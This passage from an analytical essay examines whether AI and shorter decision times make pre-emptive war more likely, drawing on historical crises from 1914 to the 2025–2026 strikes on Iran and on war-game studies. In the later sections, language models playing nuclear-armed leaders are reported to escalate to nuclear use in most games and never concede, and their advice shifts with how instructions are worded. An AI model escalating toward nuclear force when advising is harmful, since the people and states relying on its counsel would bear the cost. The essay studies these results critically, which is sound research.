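In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera examines ancient China, and Europe and the United States since 1789. He concludes that the theory that easy conquest makes war more likely does well. Larger first-strike advantages are only one of ten ways he suggests easy conquest could lead to war. Others include greater fear of decline, more secrecy, less willingness to negotiate, and leaders who seize what they want and dare others to respond.

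Statistical and long-run historical tests offer less support for the theory. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, found mixed support for the claim that an offensive advantage causes war. Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, tested whether the number of wars and lesser military disputes across the whole international system changed over time as the balance between attack and defence shifted. They also tested whether the theory explained conflict better than its rivals did. Their results cast doubt on the theory, while other theories of international relations had important explanatory power.

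Suppose the world averages 0.4 new wars a year when defence is stronger and 0.6 when attack is stronger. Over 50 years the difference would be ten wars, enough for such a test to detect if researchers have measured the balance between attack and defence well. But these models use a single balance for the whole international system, whereas a crisis depends on the forces that two governments have facing each other. In 1967 Egypt had bombers parked on open runways within reach of Israeli aircraft, a vulnerability that a worldwide average would not have reflected.

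Fearon's bargaining model also showed that making attack easier is different from making it better to strike first. So these results are strong evidence against the broad prediction that war will become more frequent if automation favours attackers, but they are less relevant to a crisis in which both governments have exposed forces and little time.

### July 1914

The First World War worried Cold War strategists more than any other case. In *Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) argues that Europeans before the war increasingly believed that attackers would have the advantage and that wars would be short. Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, expected a "brief storm". Europeans had largely ignored the evidence of recent wars, in which defenders with modern firearms had done well.

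This belief shaped the plans of the German General Staff, which expected to fight France and Russia at once. It thought Germany could beat either of them alone but would struggle against both. It therefore planned to defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its army, and then move the troops east. If Russia began mobilising a week before Germany did, Germany would lose a sixth of that time. The plan also called for German troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège in the first few days of mobilisation, so Germany could not mobilise and then wait, as Russia could.

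Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July 1914. Germany demanded that it stop, declared war on 1 August and invaded Belgium on 4 August. On this evidence, Van Evera's case looks strong that belief in the advantage of attacking made governments fear delay, and so led them to war when they might have kept negotiating.

In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), the historian Marc Trachtenberg challenged the idea that mobilisation schedules dragged governments into a war they hadn't chosen. He argued that political leaders understood what mobilising would mean and went ahead anyway. According to a review on H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for diplomatic historians, he agrees in a related essay that Germany fought a preventive war, but doesn't think this proves it was mainly responsible, because he finds similar preventive thinking among Russian and French leaders.

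Germany's conduct fits the preventive explanation better in one respect. Its leaders feared that Russia's growing army and railways would make a war unwinnable within a few years, but they wanted Russia to mobilise first so that the German public would see the war as defensive. They would probably not have waited if they had thought that only striking first mattered. RAND also notes an argument that the crisis had more to do with alliance commitments than with pressure to pre-empt. The fear of losing time probably sped up the last few days of the crisis, but the outcome depended more on earlier choices.

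The general staff narrowed those choices. On 30 July, while Bethmann was urging Austria-Hungary to consider mediation, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, urged the Austro-Hungarian army to mobilise against Russia. The Austrian foreign minister reportedly asked who was in charge in Berlin. On 1 August the Kaiser briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war and wanted to send the whole army east. Moltke told him that nobody could improvise the movement of so many men. The staff had planned in such detail, and for so few contingencies, that the Kaiser had only one plan to choose.

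Machine guns and barbed wire then made defence much stronger than the planners had expected. RAND stresses that leaders act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defence, and that they may be wrong. The exaggerated claims about military AI that worry Weisiger could mislead leaders in the same way.

### China enters the Korean War

China's attack in 1950 fits Reiter's category less well. American-led UN forces crossed into North Korea that October and advanced towards the Chinese border. China warned through the Indian ambassador that it would intervene, but American leaders didn't take it seriously. Chinese troops secretly crossed the Yalu River, fought for about two weeks, withdrew into the mountains, and attacked in full strength in late November.

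Surprise gave China a great advantage, and the UN army retreated south in disorder. But the United States had no plan to invade China. Mao Zedong seems to have feared that a hostile army on the border might attack one day, and thought Korea a better place to fight it than north-east China, which is close to a preventive motive. China also waited almost three weeks between its two offensives, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that an American attack was days away. If this war counts as preventive, only two wars remain on Reiter's list of pre-emptive wars.

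### Israel strikes in 1967

The 1967 crisis began on 13 May, when the Soviet Union wrongly told Egypt that 10 to 12 Israeli brigades had gathered to invade Syria. The Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, sent his chief of staff to check. On 15 May the chief of staff reported that he had found nothing to confirm the claim, but Egyptian troops were already moving into the Sinai desert. According to RAND, Nasser felt he had to act to keep his credibility and restrain Syria. He learned the result in time to turn back, but on 17 May he demanded that UN peacekeepers leave, and on 22 May he announced that he would close the Straits of Tiran, Israel's route to the Red Sea. Faster verification wouldn't have helped much, because he had political reasons to continue.

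Israel had a strong military case for striking first. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol expected the first five minutes of any war to be decisive and wondered "who will attack the other's airfields first". The air force had a detailed plan, called Focus, for destroying Egyptian aircraft on the ground. By 19 May Yitzhak Rabin, the chief of staff, was considering using it. After two Egyptian reconnaissance flights over the nuclear reactor at Dimona, some Israeli leaders also feared an air raid on it.

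Yet the Israeli government waited more than two weeks. It remembered how angrily the United States had reacted to Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, and it wanted to give American diplomacy a chance. Waiting disrupted the economy because the army depended on reservists, who were away from their jobs. By early June the United States seemed less opposed to an attack, and on 1 June Moshe Dayan, who favoured immediate action, became defence minister. The cabinet voted for war on 4 June.

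Israel's air strike the next morning destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, and Israel destroyed most of Syria's soon after. By the usual estimates, Egypt lost about 300 aircraft on the first day and Israel about 20. In less than a week Israel captured the Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and the Golan Heights. The political result was less clear. Soviet supplies left Egypt better armed by October 1968 than before the war, and 1.1 million more Palestinians came under Israeli control.

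Few battles show the advantage of striking first as plainly as Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt, but it is much less certain that Israel was pre-empting an attack. RAND quotes a historian who says most commentators agree that Nasser "neither wanted nor planned to go to war". Menachem Begin, who sat in the Israeli cabinet in 1967, said in 1982 that Egypt's deployment didn't prove it was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack Egypt. Other Israeli leaders expected an attack, and Nasser's intentions could have changed. But they also had to weigh the need for American consent, the cost of keeping reservists away from work, and their wish to restore Israel's power to deter its neighbours.

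The case also shows that a fast attack can follow a slow decision. The pilots had minutes to catch the Egyptian aircraft on the ground, but the cabinet took three weeks to decide whether to send them.

### Israel waits in 1973

In October 1973 Israel had much better evidence that an attack was coming, but chose not to strike first. For three years its intelligence services had called war unlikely, and they dismissed Egyptian troop movements as an exercise. Then the families of Soviet advisers suddenly left Cairo and Damascus, Soviet ships left Egyptian ports, and aerial photographs showed Arab forces deploying. Around midnight on 5 October, a senior Egyptian source reported that the attack would come the next day.

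Early on 6 October the chief of staff, David Elazar, asked to mobilise about 200,000 troops and to bomb Syrian airfields and anti-aircraft missiles early that afternoon. Dayan wanted only about 50,000 troops and no strike. Prime Minister Golda Meir allowed 100,000 to 120,000 and rejected the strike. "If we strike first, we won't get help from anybody," she said. The US government wasn't convinced that an attack was coming, and if Israel struck first, it could never prove that Egypt and Syria had been about to attack.

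Schelling's threshold helps explain why a leader might hold back even when she is almost sure of an attack. In the starting example, a government loses 20 by striking a peaceful rival, 100 by being struck while it waits, and 80 if both strike, which puts the threshold at 0.5. Now suppose that attacking also loses it foreign support worth 15, whether or not the rival was about to strike. Its losses from attacking rise to 35 and 95, and the threshold rises to 0.875. If the lost support is worth 20, striking first never reduces the government's expected losses, even when it is certain the rival will attack.

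Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon. The warning had been of an attack "by dark", but this became six o'clock as officials passed it along. Even if Meir had approved Elazar's air strike, it might have begun only shortly before the Arab attack, or at the same time. Israel lost ground before regaining the initiative, and more than 2,000 of its soldiers died in the war. But it received an American airlift of weapons. Public anger afterward was mostly about the intelligence failure, not Meir's refusal to strike.

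Waiting was also less risky for Israel than it had been in 1967. The land it had captured put its cities further from Egyptian and Syrian troops, so a first strike was less likely to decide the war. This gave Israel some of the security that a second-strike force gives a nuclear power.

### Kennedy and the missiles in Cuba

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is closer to the preventive cases. American officials did not expect the Soviet Union to fire its missiles from Cuba without provocation, but they had to decide quickly whether to attack the missile sites before technicians finished them. After a spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, American analysts estimated that those for medium-range missiles would be ready in a week. An attack would be much more dangerous after that.

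The Joint Chiefs of Staff pressed for a large air strike followed by an invasion. On 19 October General Curtis LeMay, head of the Air Force, told President Kennedy that a blockade would be almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. But Kennedy's military advisers couldn't promise that bombing would destroy every missile. If each of 24 launchers had a separate 90 per cent chance of being hit, the chance of hitting them all would be 8 per cent, and any surviving launchers might fire at American cities. As RAND concludes, the United States effectively had no first-strike advantage.

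Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, objected on moral grounds, comparing a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. On 20 October the president's advisers narrowly agreed on a naval blockade, which they called a quarantine. Many of them expected it to fail and air strikes to follow, but it gave more time for diplomacy. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey.

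Time made a large difference to this decision. On the first day, most of the advisers accepted that the United States would have to use force, but they then had almost a week to examine the air strike's weaknesses in secret. Kennedy said that December that they probably wouldn't have chosen as prudently if they had needed to act within the first 24 hours. He was judging his own decision, but this is an unusually direct statement from a president that a shorter deadline might have led to war.

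Kennedy also kept tight control over how the Navy carried out the blockade. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, asked the head of the Navy, Admiral George Anderson, exactly what his ships would do if a Soviet vessel refused to stop. Anderson thought the Navy knew how to run a blockade. McNamara worried that a captain following normal procedure might start a fight, when the ships were there to send Khrushchev a message. On 27 October a Soviet missile brought down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy held back the retaliatory strike that his advisers had earlier agreed on.

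Central control therefore restrained the use of force in 1962. The same was partly true in Israel, where Eshkol delayed an attack that Rabin was ready to make and Meir refused the one Elazar wanted. In 1914 Moltke pressed for mobilisation while Bethmann, at least for a day or two, tried to slow events down. In all four crises senior officers favoured moving sooner than their political leaders did, although in 1967 a politician, Dayan, helped bring about the decision to go to war. Officers have reason to favour moving early because their job is to win a war if one comes, and waiting usually makes that harder.

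But Kennedy consulted more than a dozen advisers, who disagreed with each other, and he used what the Air Force told him about the limits of bombing to reject its recommendation. A president who had kept control but had no time for that advice would have had to decide without hearing the disagreements or the Air Force's account of those limits.

Kennedy's control over his own forces also had gaps, and he couldn't control what frightened Soviet officers would do. On 27 October another American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. American warships dropped small signalling charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain, who was out of contact with Moscow, considered firing it. Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range missiles with nuclear warheads, and scholars still dispute whether local commanders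 had authority to use them against an invasion.

### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025 and called the attack pre-emptive. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that day that Iran might build a nuclear weapon within a few months or a year. The head of US national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran wasn't building one. Even if Netanyahu was right, the motive was preventive rather than pre-emptive, because the weapon was still months away. The American operation that followed, Midnight Hammer, also targeted nuclear sites and had the same motive.

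A short decision window did not force the date of Israel's attack on Iran either. Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had first planned to attack in April. Aircraft and smuggled drones struck together, and the opening strikes killed several of Iran's top commanders. Israeli officials told reporters that AI had helped them sort intelligence about targets. It probably saved analysts a lot of work, but getting drones into Iran and finding out where generals slept also took spies and months of preparation.

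Epic Fury, the larger attack of 28 February 2026, is harder to classify because officials gave different reasons for it. President Trump spoke of imminent threats from Iran. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said a few days later that the United States had struck first to reduce casualties, because it knew Israel was going to attack and expected Iran to retaliate against American forces. Trump denied that Israel had forced him to act and said he believed Iran was going to attack. Pentagon officials reportedly told congressional staff that they had no intelligence that Iran planned to attack American forces first.

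If Rubio's account is right, the American attack was an unusual case of pre-emption, because the feared Iranian attack would have been a response to an Israeli one. The United States could also have tried to remove the danger by persuading Israel to wait. The American attack came after weeks of military build-up and during negotiations with Iran. Nothing public suggests that automated warning left the president with only minutes or hours to decide.

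Automation contributed more to the scale of the opening attack. NDTV's *Let AI Do It* (2026) reports that American and Israeli forces together carried out about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), citing the *Washington Post*, says AI helped American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The US military's own claims are vaguer. Its regional spokesman said that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster", and Admiral Cooper said the opening attack was twice the scale of the one in Iraq in 2003.

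It is hard to tell how much Maven contributed to this. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) assumes that it played a central role, but reports that neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment on how it had performed. The article also cites an estimate from the think tank CSIS that American forces were hitting between 300 and 500 targets a day after three weeks, at most half the first day's pace. The pace might have held up better if software had been finding 1,000 new targets a day and aircraft and weapons had been available to hit them. A list that planners had prepared and checked before the war explains the early peak at least as well as Maven does, although the counts may not all measure the same thing.

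The software may have made a bigger difference once fighting had begun, when each side was trying to hit the other's launchers before they fired. RAND calls this operational pre-emption, which means acting during a war to get ahead of the enemy's next move. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that AI sped up the process of finding and striking targets, but warns that analysts still have to know when to question the AI.

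The war didn't end quickly. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reported in late November that American and Israeli forces had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day and that 13,000 targets had been struck within a month. Yet nearly nine months after the opening attack, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Former officials told him that the AI systems had largely done what their programmers intended. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for military victory.

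Feldstein's remark is similar to the "brief storm" of 1914. It suggests that automation might encourage war by making leaders overconfident about a fast opening, even if they don't fear an attack. But he was judging from outside after the war had gone badly, and he offered no record of what Trump believed when he gave the order. The United States was also so much stronger than Iran that it had little reason to fear losing the war by waiting. Political leaders decided to attack in both 2025 and 2026, so keeping decisions at the top doesn't in itself make restraint more likely.

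### Why the small number of cases can mislead

Reiter's count shows that few wars have been pre-emptive, but it doesn't show how dangerous a large first-strike advantage is. That depends on how many crises involved one, and nobody has a reliable count of those. Suppose there have been 1,000 serious crises since 1815, of which 67 led to war, three of them pre-emptive. If only ten of those crises combined a large first-strike advantage with real fear of attack, 30 per cent of such crises ended in pre-emptive war, but if 100 did, the figure is 3 per cent.

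Such crises may be rare because governments work to avoid them. The United States and the Soviet Union spent heavily on submarines and hardened silos so that neither could disarm the other. Egypt built concrete shelters for its aircraft after 1967, which made a repeat of Israel's raid much harder. If so, the record mostly reflects successful precautions, and a technology that defeated them could make pre-emption more common than it has ever been.

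Alternatively, the dangerous crises may have happened, and leaders were careful because they recognised the danger. Kennedy had recently read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how Europe went to war in 1914, and told his brother that he didn't want anyone to write a similar book about October 1962. Meir instead held back because she knew that attacking first would damage American support for Israel. This explanation is more reassuring about automation, because the political damage from attacking first doesn't shrink when software gets faster.

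The cases give some support to both explanations but can't settle how much each matters. RAND warns against using its 12 case studies to estimate how often states strike first, because its researchers chose them for their relevance to American policy. The cases are more useful for comparing decisions, and the best comparison is between Israel's decisions in 1967 and 1973. Israel faced much the same enemies both times and had a first-strike plan ready. It attacked in 1967, when the threat was uncertain, and held back in 1973, when the threat was almost certain, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of attack alone drove the decision.

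Both kinds of protection take time to work. Egypt needed years to build its shelters, and Kennedy needed most of a week to talk himself and his advisers out of an air strike. A software update could improve one country's targeting within months, before its enemy had moved or sheltered its forces. The enemy's leaders might not know they were in more danger until a crisis began.

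## What experiments and war games show about short decision times

Researchers could test whether shorter decision times lead to more first strikes by putting many players through the same imaginary crisis and varying only the time they have to decide. But the best-known studies mostly vary something else. Some change what players know about a rival's AI, and others have language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make the decisions.

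### Attacking out of fear in the laboratory

Schelling's burglar might shoot because he is frightened or because he wants the silver, and such motives are hard to tell apart in a real war. Laboratory games can isolate fear by making an attack unprofitable. Two examples are Abbink and de Haan's first-strike game (2014) and the game in *Preemptive Strike* (2013), by Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi.

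Simunovic and her colleagues paired students, gave them money and let each press a button. Pressing it cost the attacker a little and the victim much more, and stopped the victim from hitting back. An attacker ended up poorer than if neither had pressed, so greed couldn't explain an attack. Other students played a version in which only one of the pair had a button, so that player had nothing to fear. Students attacked much more often when both had a button.

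Suppose, for illustration, that a player loses 1 by pressing the button and 10 by being attacked. If both try to press and each is equally likely to be first, each expects to lose 5.5. By Schelling's rule, pressing is then the better choice for anyone who sees more than an 18 per cent chance that the other player will press. Strangers who can't talk to each other could easily be that suspicious.

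This is good evidence that fear alone can make people attack someone who has nothing to gain by attacking them. It is much weaker evidence about governments, which can telephone each other, have allies to lose and may face retaliation. The game was a race, since only the first press counted, but the researchers compared two buttons with one and didn't test whether a slower game would change the results.

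### Experienced players and a rival with AI

RAND came closer to testing speed in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), which describes a war game about a future crisis in East Asia where both sides relied heavily on autonomous forces. The researchers reported that the speed of those forces led to unintended escalation. They also thought machines would probably be worse than people at recognising an attempt to back down. But RAND ran no matching game with slower forces, so it couldn't tell how much of the escalation came from speed and how much from the scenario.

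The exercises in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* did have a comparison group. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience played the leaders of Green, a nuclear-armed state. Green's ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. CSIS randomly split the players into two groups. One group's intelligence briefing described Purple's military AI. The other group knew that Purple had such systems but not how its leaders used them. Everything else was the same, and Purple followed a script.

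In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, which CSIS had graded from 1 (mild) to 6 (severe). The average severity of choices didn't differ significantly between players who knew about Purple's AI and players who didn't. The informed players chose the mildest responses ten times, against four times in the other group. The uninformed players chose moves in the middle of the scale 60 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for the informed group. CSIS interprets these mid-scale moves as probing, meaning that players pushed a little to find out how Purple would react.

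Purple then attacked an Orange airfield and naval base, killing four Green military advisers. In the last round it hit Green's airfields, intelligence satellites and early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. This time the groups responded differently. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while the others chose a heavier conventional attack, which they argued would end the crisis sooner. Both groups rated the risk of nuclear escalation about the same.

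CSIS concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own", which goes beyond what the exercises can show. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so comparing them measures the effect of knowing about the AI, not the effect of the AI itself. The groups were also very small, with 14 and 15 players. If 2 players in the first group and 8 in the second had recommended some drastic step, even that gap, 14 per cent against 53, would just miss the usual standard for statistical significance. CSIS asks for more players and more levels of AI capability.

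The exercises are also a poor test of pre-emption. Both countries had second-strike forces, which reduce the reward for striking first, and the script called for Purple to attack whatever the players did. The exercises therefore couldn't measure how often players would have attacked first if they had thought Purple was about to strike.

The players' discussions are more useful than the statistics. Players in both groups looked for ways to slow the crisis. Some wanted more diplomacy, and some who knew about Purple's AI wanted to disrupt the systems that supported its leaders' decisions, so that Purple couldn't retaliate at machine speed. This doesn't fit the idea that leaders facing a fast rival will simply hurry. But an attack meant to buy time could look to Purple like the start of a disarming strike. CSIS recognises part of this danger when it warns against blinding a rival that might have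 an automated retaliation system like Perimeter.

At a later workshop, which NATO's chief scientist's office co-organised for the Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, participants discussed how to respond to a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They considered it politically unacceptable to use a nuclear explosion to disable the drones' electronics. The report concludes that the target, the damage and the casualties matter more to escalation than whether a weapon uses AI. However, participants ranked these responses in a discussion, without having to react to an unfolding attack under time pressure.

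Experts don't necessarily accept an AI system's advice as quickly as it arrives. At a workshop on a crisis over Taiwan, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) offered participants an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences. The participants immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it made its recommendations. Such questions could use up some of the staff time that a tool like this saves. People with only ten minutes to decide might skip the questions, but the workshop didn't test this.

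Leaders might also choose automation for reasons other than speed. In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British MPs and members of the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia, backed by a nuclear threat. They found that automating the threat could make it more credible and respondents more willing to back down. An automated system might not let its owner cancel the threatened action at the last moment.

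The central-control claim omits this reason for a leader to give up control. But respondents judged only a written description of a threat, and a real system would be as vulnerable to false alarms as Perimeter.

### A language model with a deadline

Researchers began testing language models in war games because senior officials are scarce and games with them are slow. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play rival countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, according to a brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared 107 human experts with players simulated by language models in a crisis between the United States and China. Both studies used models that are now old.

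*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed recent study and the only one of these to include deadlines. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself.

In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose its real one. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that Payne had placed on a scale from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities). The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers. Once a model's action reached the nuclear part of the scale, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would make it more severe, and the opponent wouldn't know it was an accident.

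Nine games were open-ended, running for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, after which whoever held more territory won. The deadline seems to have greatly affected GPT-5.2, which lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its median peak on the scale rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat to destroy major cities and a final warning). Claude's peak was around 850 with or without a deadline, though it won all six of its open-ended games and only two of six with a deadline.

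If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce a split as lopsided as GPT-5.2's wins and losses about 6 per cent of the time. The change in its escalation is harder to attribute to chance, because the model crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

But the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, defeat meant the end of the government and possibly the leader's execution, and the instructions added that "all options must be considered". The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would have been a better test.

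The game's rules also encouraged escalation near a deadline, because the side that escalated further in a turn usually gained territory. A model that was losing on the last turn had nothing more to lose by escalating, whereas in an open-ended game it could hold back and might recover later. Half of the games with deadlines ended on the deadline or within two turns of it.

Payne's deadline also differs from a short decision window because it limited how many turns were left, not how much the models could reason in each turn. They wrote about 780,000 words over the tournament, roughly three times as many as Kennedy's advisers spoke in their recorded meetings on Cuba. The deadline was more like the wait for the Cuban missiles to become ready than a president's six minutes to decide. If the result applies to people at all, it suggests that a government with plenty of time for analysis could still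 become more dangerous as an opportunity closes.

One of Payne's scenarios is close to pure pre-emption. Each model was told that its opponent was preparing a huge nuclear strike, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that failure to act meant "certain destruction". Gemini chose an all-out nuclear attack by the fourth turn. In another game, Claude de-escalated on that turn, reasoning that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which an accident turned into all-out war. Attack is the expected response to instructions like these, so the scenario is a poor guide to how often a model would strike first on ambiguous evidence.

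The best-known result, which Common Dreams reported under the headline *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time*, is that at least one side crossed the line for tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games. The 95% is therefore a share of games, not of decisions. The count may be too high, because Payne included every action above that line, and two of them, the threat to cities and the final warning, are threats rather than uses of nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately.

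No model ever made a concession, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions of some kind. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to where they had started. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions harder for models than escalation, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring may also have discouraged concessions, since a side that conceded would usually lose ground.

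### How much depends on the instructions

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) challenged Payne's findings with another war game. AI models ran two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute, and found ways out of the crisis until League and Dawson told one side to win the dispute. They ran too few games to reliably estimate how often models escalate, but the results suggest that some of the aggression in such studies comes from the goals researchers set.

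Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this more systematically by repeating part of the Rivera experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, which played all eight countries through a 14-day crisis. They ran ten games for each version and scored each action from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation.

| Change to the model or its instructions | Average escalation score | Reduction |
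|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Less randomness in its choice of words | 3.96 | 38% |
| Almost no randomness | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asked to weigh its goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asked to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent. With the de-escalation request, there were no nuclear actions, but there had been only about six across the ten original games. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results support a narrower point, because they tested one model and didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that always advised retreat would have scored very well.

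If fewer than 50 extra words can more than halve the escalation in a model's advice, different words could presumably increase it. Whoever writes the instructions for a leader's decision-support system would have some of the influence a chief of staff has now, and the leader might never see those instructions.

The choice of model also matters. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reports that LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulated crisis, against 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The models' tolerance of civilian harm rose by about two-thirds between the early and late turns. A staff that tested a model only on early turns would therefore underestimate its tolerance of civilian harm.

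Leaders of different countries can also get different advice from the same AI model on the same question. Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, in *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, found that all eight models they tested recommended more escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising China and Russia.

### When an opportunity is about to close

*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) varied a different kind of time limit. Chupilkin told GPT-4o-mini that it led a nuclear-armed country and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing it was to order an invasion or other intervention within a month. He varied seven facts, including whether the opportunity was "closing soon" or would remain for a year. He ran every combination 100 times in each of five scenarios, which produced 64,000 answers.

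| Fact given to the model | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| High public support at home | +25.6 |
| High chance of a quick victory | +22.9 |
| Opportunity about to close | +1.1 |
| Many civilian deaths | −5.7 |
| Severe economic damage | −6.5 |
| Many military deaths | −7.6 |
| Universal international condemnation | −8.9 |

The closing opportunity had hardly any effect on this model. Chupilkin then tried one scenario, a war to keep a neighbour within a great power's sphere of influence, on four other models. The closing opportunity changed the score by less than two points for three of them, but added 19 points for Claude Sonnet 3.5. That model also gave invasion a lower score when victory was likely, which suggests it had trouble with the question.

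None of this tests pre-emption. Chupilkin calls one of his scenarios a pre-emptive war, but its motive is preventive, because the enemy may be rebuilding weapons of mass destruction, as the United States claimed about Iraq in 2003. The models he used are about two years old, and GPT-5.2's behaviour in Payne's games suggests that newer ones may react more strongly to a last chance.

His results include the effect of foreign condemnation, which laboratory games leave out. Condemnation reduced willingness to invade by nearly nine points, while public support increased it by much more. In October 1973, the likely reaction of a single ally was enough to stop Meir from striking.

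### Comparing people with models

CSIS's players looked for ways to slow the crisis down, while Payne's models never conceded anything. The designs of the games could explain this difference, because CSIS gave its players diplomatic options and told them to limit the risk of a wider war, while Payne's scoring rewarded whoever escalated more. Testing whether people are more careful than models would require both to play the same game.

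Two studies came closer to that, but their results differ. Payne writes that Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than the human experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) reports a December 2023 game at George Mason University in which the human team was at times aggressive and the AI's advice was more reactive and defensive. The studies used different models, scenarios and players, so neither result establishes a general rule.

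Another commentary in the online magazine War on the Rocks argues that language models playing war games provide data about language models. That seems right for now, though Payne thinks models could eventually help researchers explore human crises, once their behavior has been carefully compared with people's. His study is still relevant to real decisions, because officials may ask such models for advice. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), he said that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that strategists already use these systems for decision support.

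The main experiments involve time in very different ways:

| Study | Who decided | What the researchers varied | How time came into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | Students | Whether the other player could attack | A race to press first, in every game |
| RAND (2020) | War-game players | Nothing | Fast autonomous forces throughout |
| CSIS | 29 national security professionals | What they knew about a rival's AI | Not varied |
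| Schwartz and Horowitz | British MPs and members of the public | Whether a nuclear threat was automated | Not varied |
| Payne | Three language models | Model, scenario and deadline | Fewer turns, with no less reasoning in each |
| Chupilkin | Five language models | Seven facts about a possible war | An opportunity that was closing or stable |
| Elbaum and Panter | One language model | Randomness and instructions | Not varied |

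None of these researchers gave some players less time to think than others and compared how many in each group struck first. CSIS's finding that AI had no effect therefore doesn't rule out the possibility that short decision windows are dangerous. Nor is the escalation in Payne's games evidence that haste causes escalation.

These experiments and war games provide even less evidence about central control. Payne's simulated leaders had no staff to consult or ignore, and CSIS's players had no operational commander whose decisions they could take over. Experts in the Carnegie workshop did question a machine's advice. But Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher at Princeton University, told *New Scientist* that planners may have more reason to rely on AI when time is extremely short, according to Common Dreams. Both could be true if people question the software until they run out of time and then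 accept whatever it recommends.

Real leaders also differ from players in ways that could make them either more or less likely to attack. A player who starts a nuclear war suffers none of its consequences, which may make aggression easier. Players may take risks out of curiosity, or hold back because colleagues are watching. A real leader may be exhausted and frightened, and may have spent years publicly promising to be tough. Payne thinks fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack it, but in the laboratory game people attacked out of fear.

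Researchers could test the effect of short decision times more directly by giving two randomly chosen groups the same warning of an attack, allowing one group ten minutes and the other an hour, and recording whom the players consulted and whether they struck. If 20 per cent would strike with an hour and 40 per cent with ten minutes, the researchers would need about 80 players in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is more than five times as many as CSIS recruited, and few of them would have had to make such a decision before.
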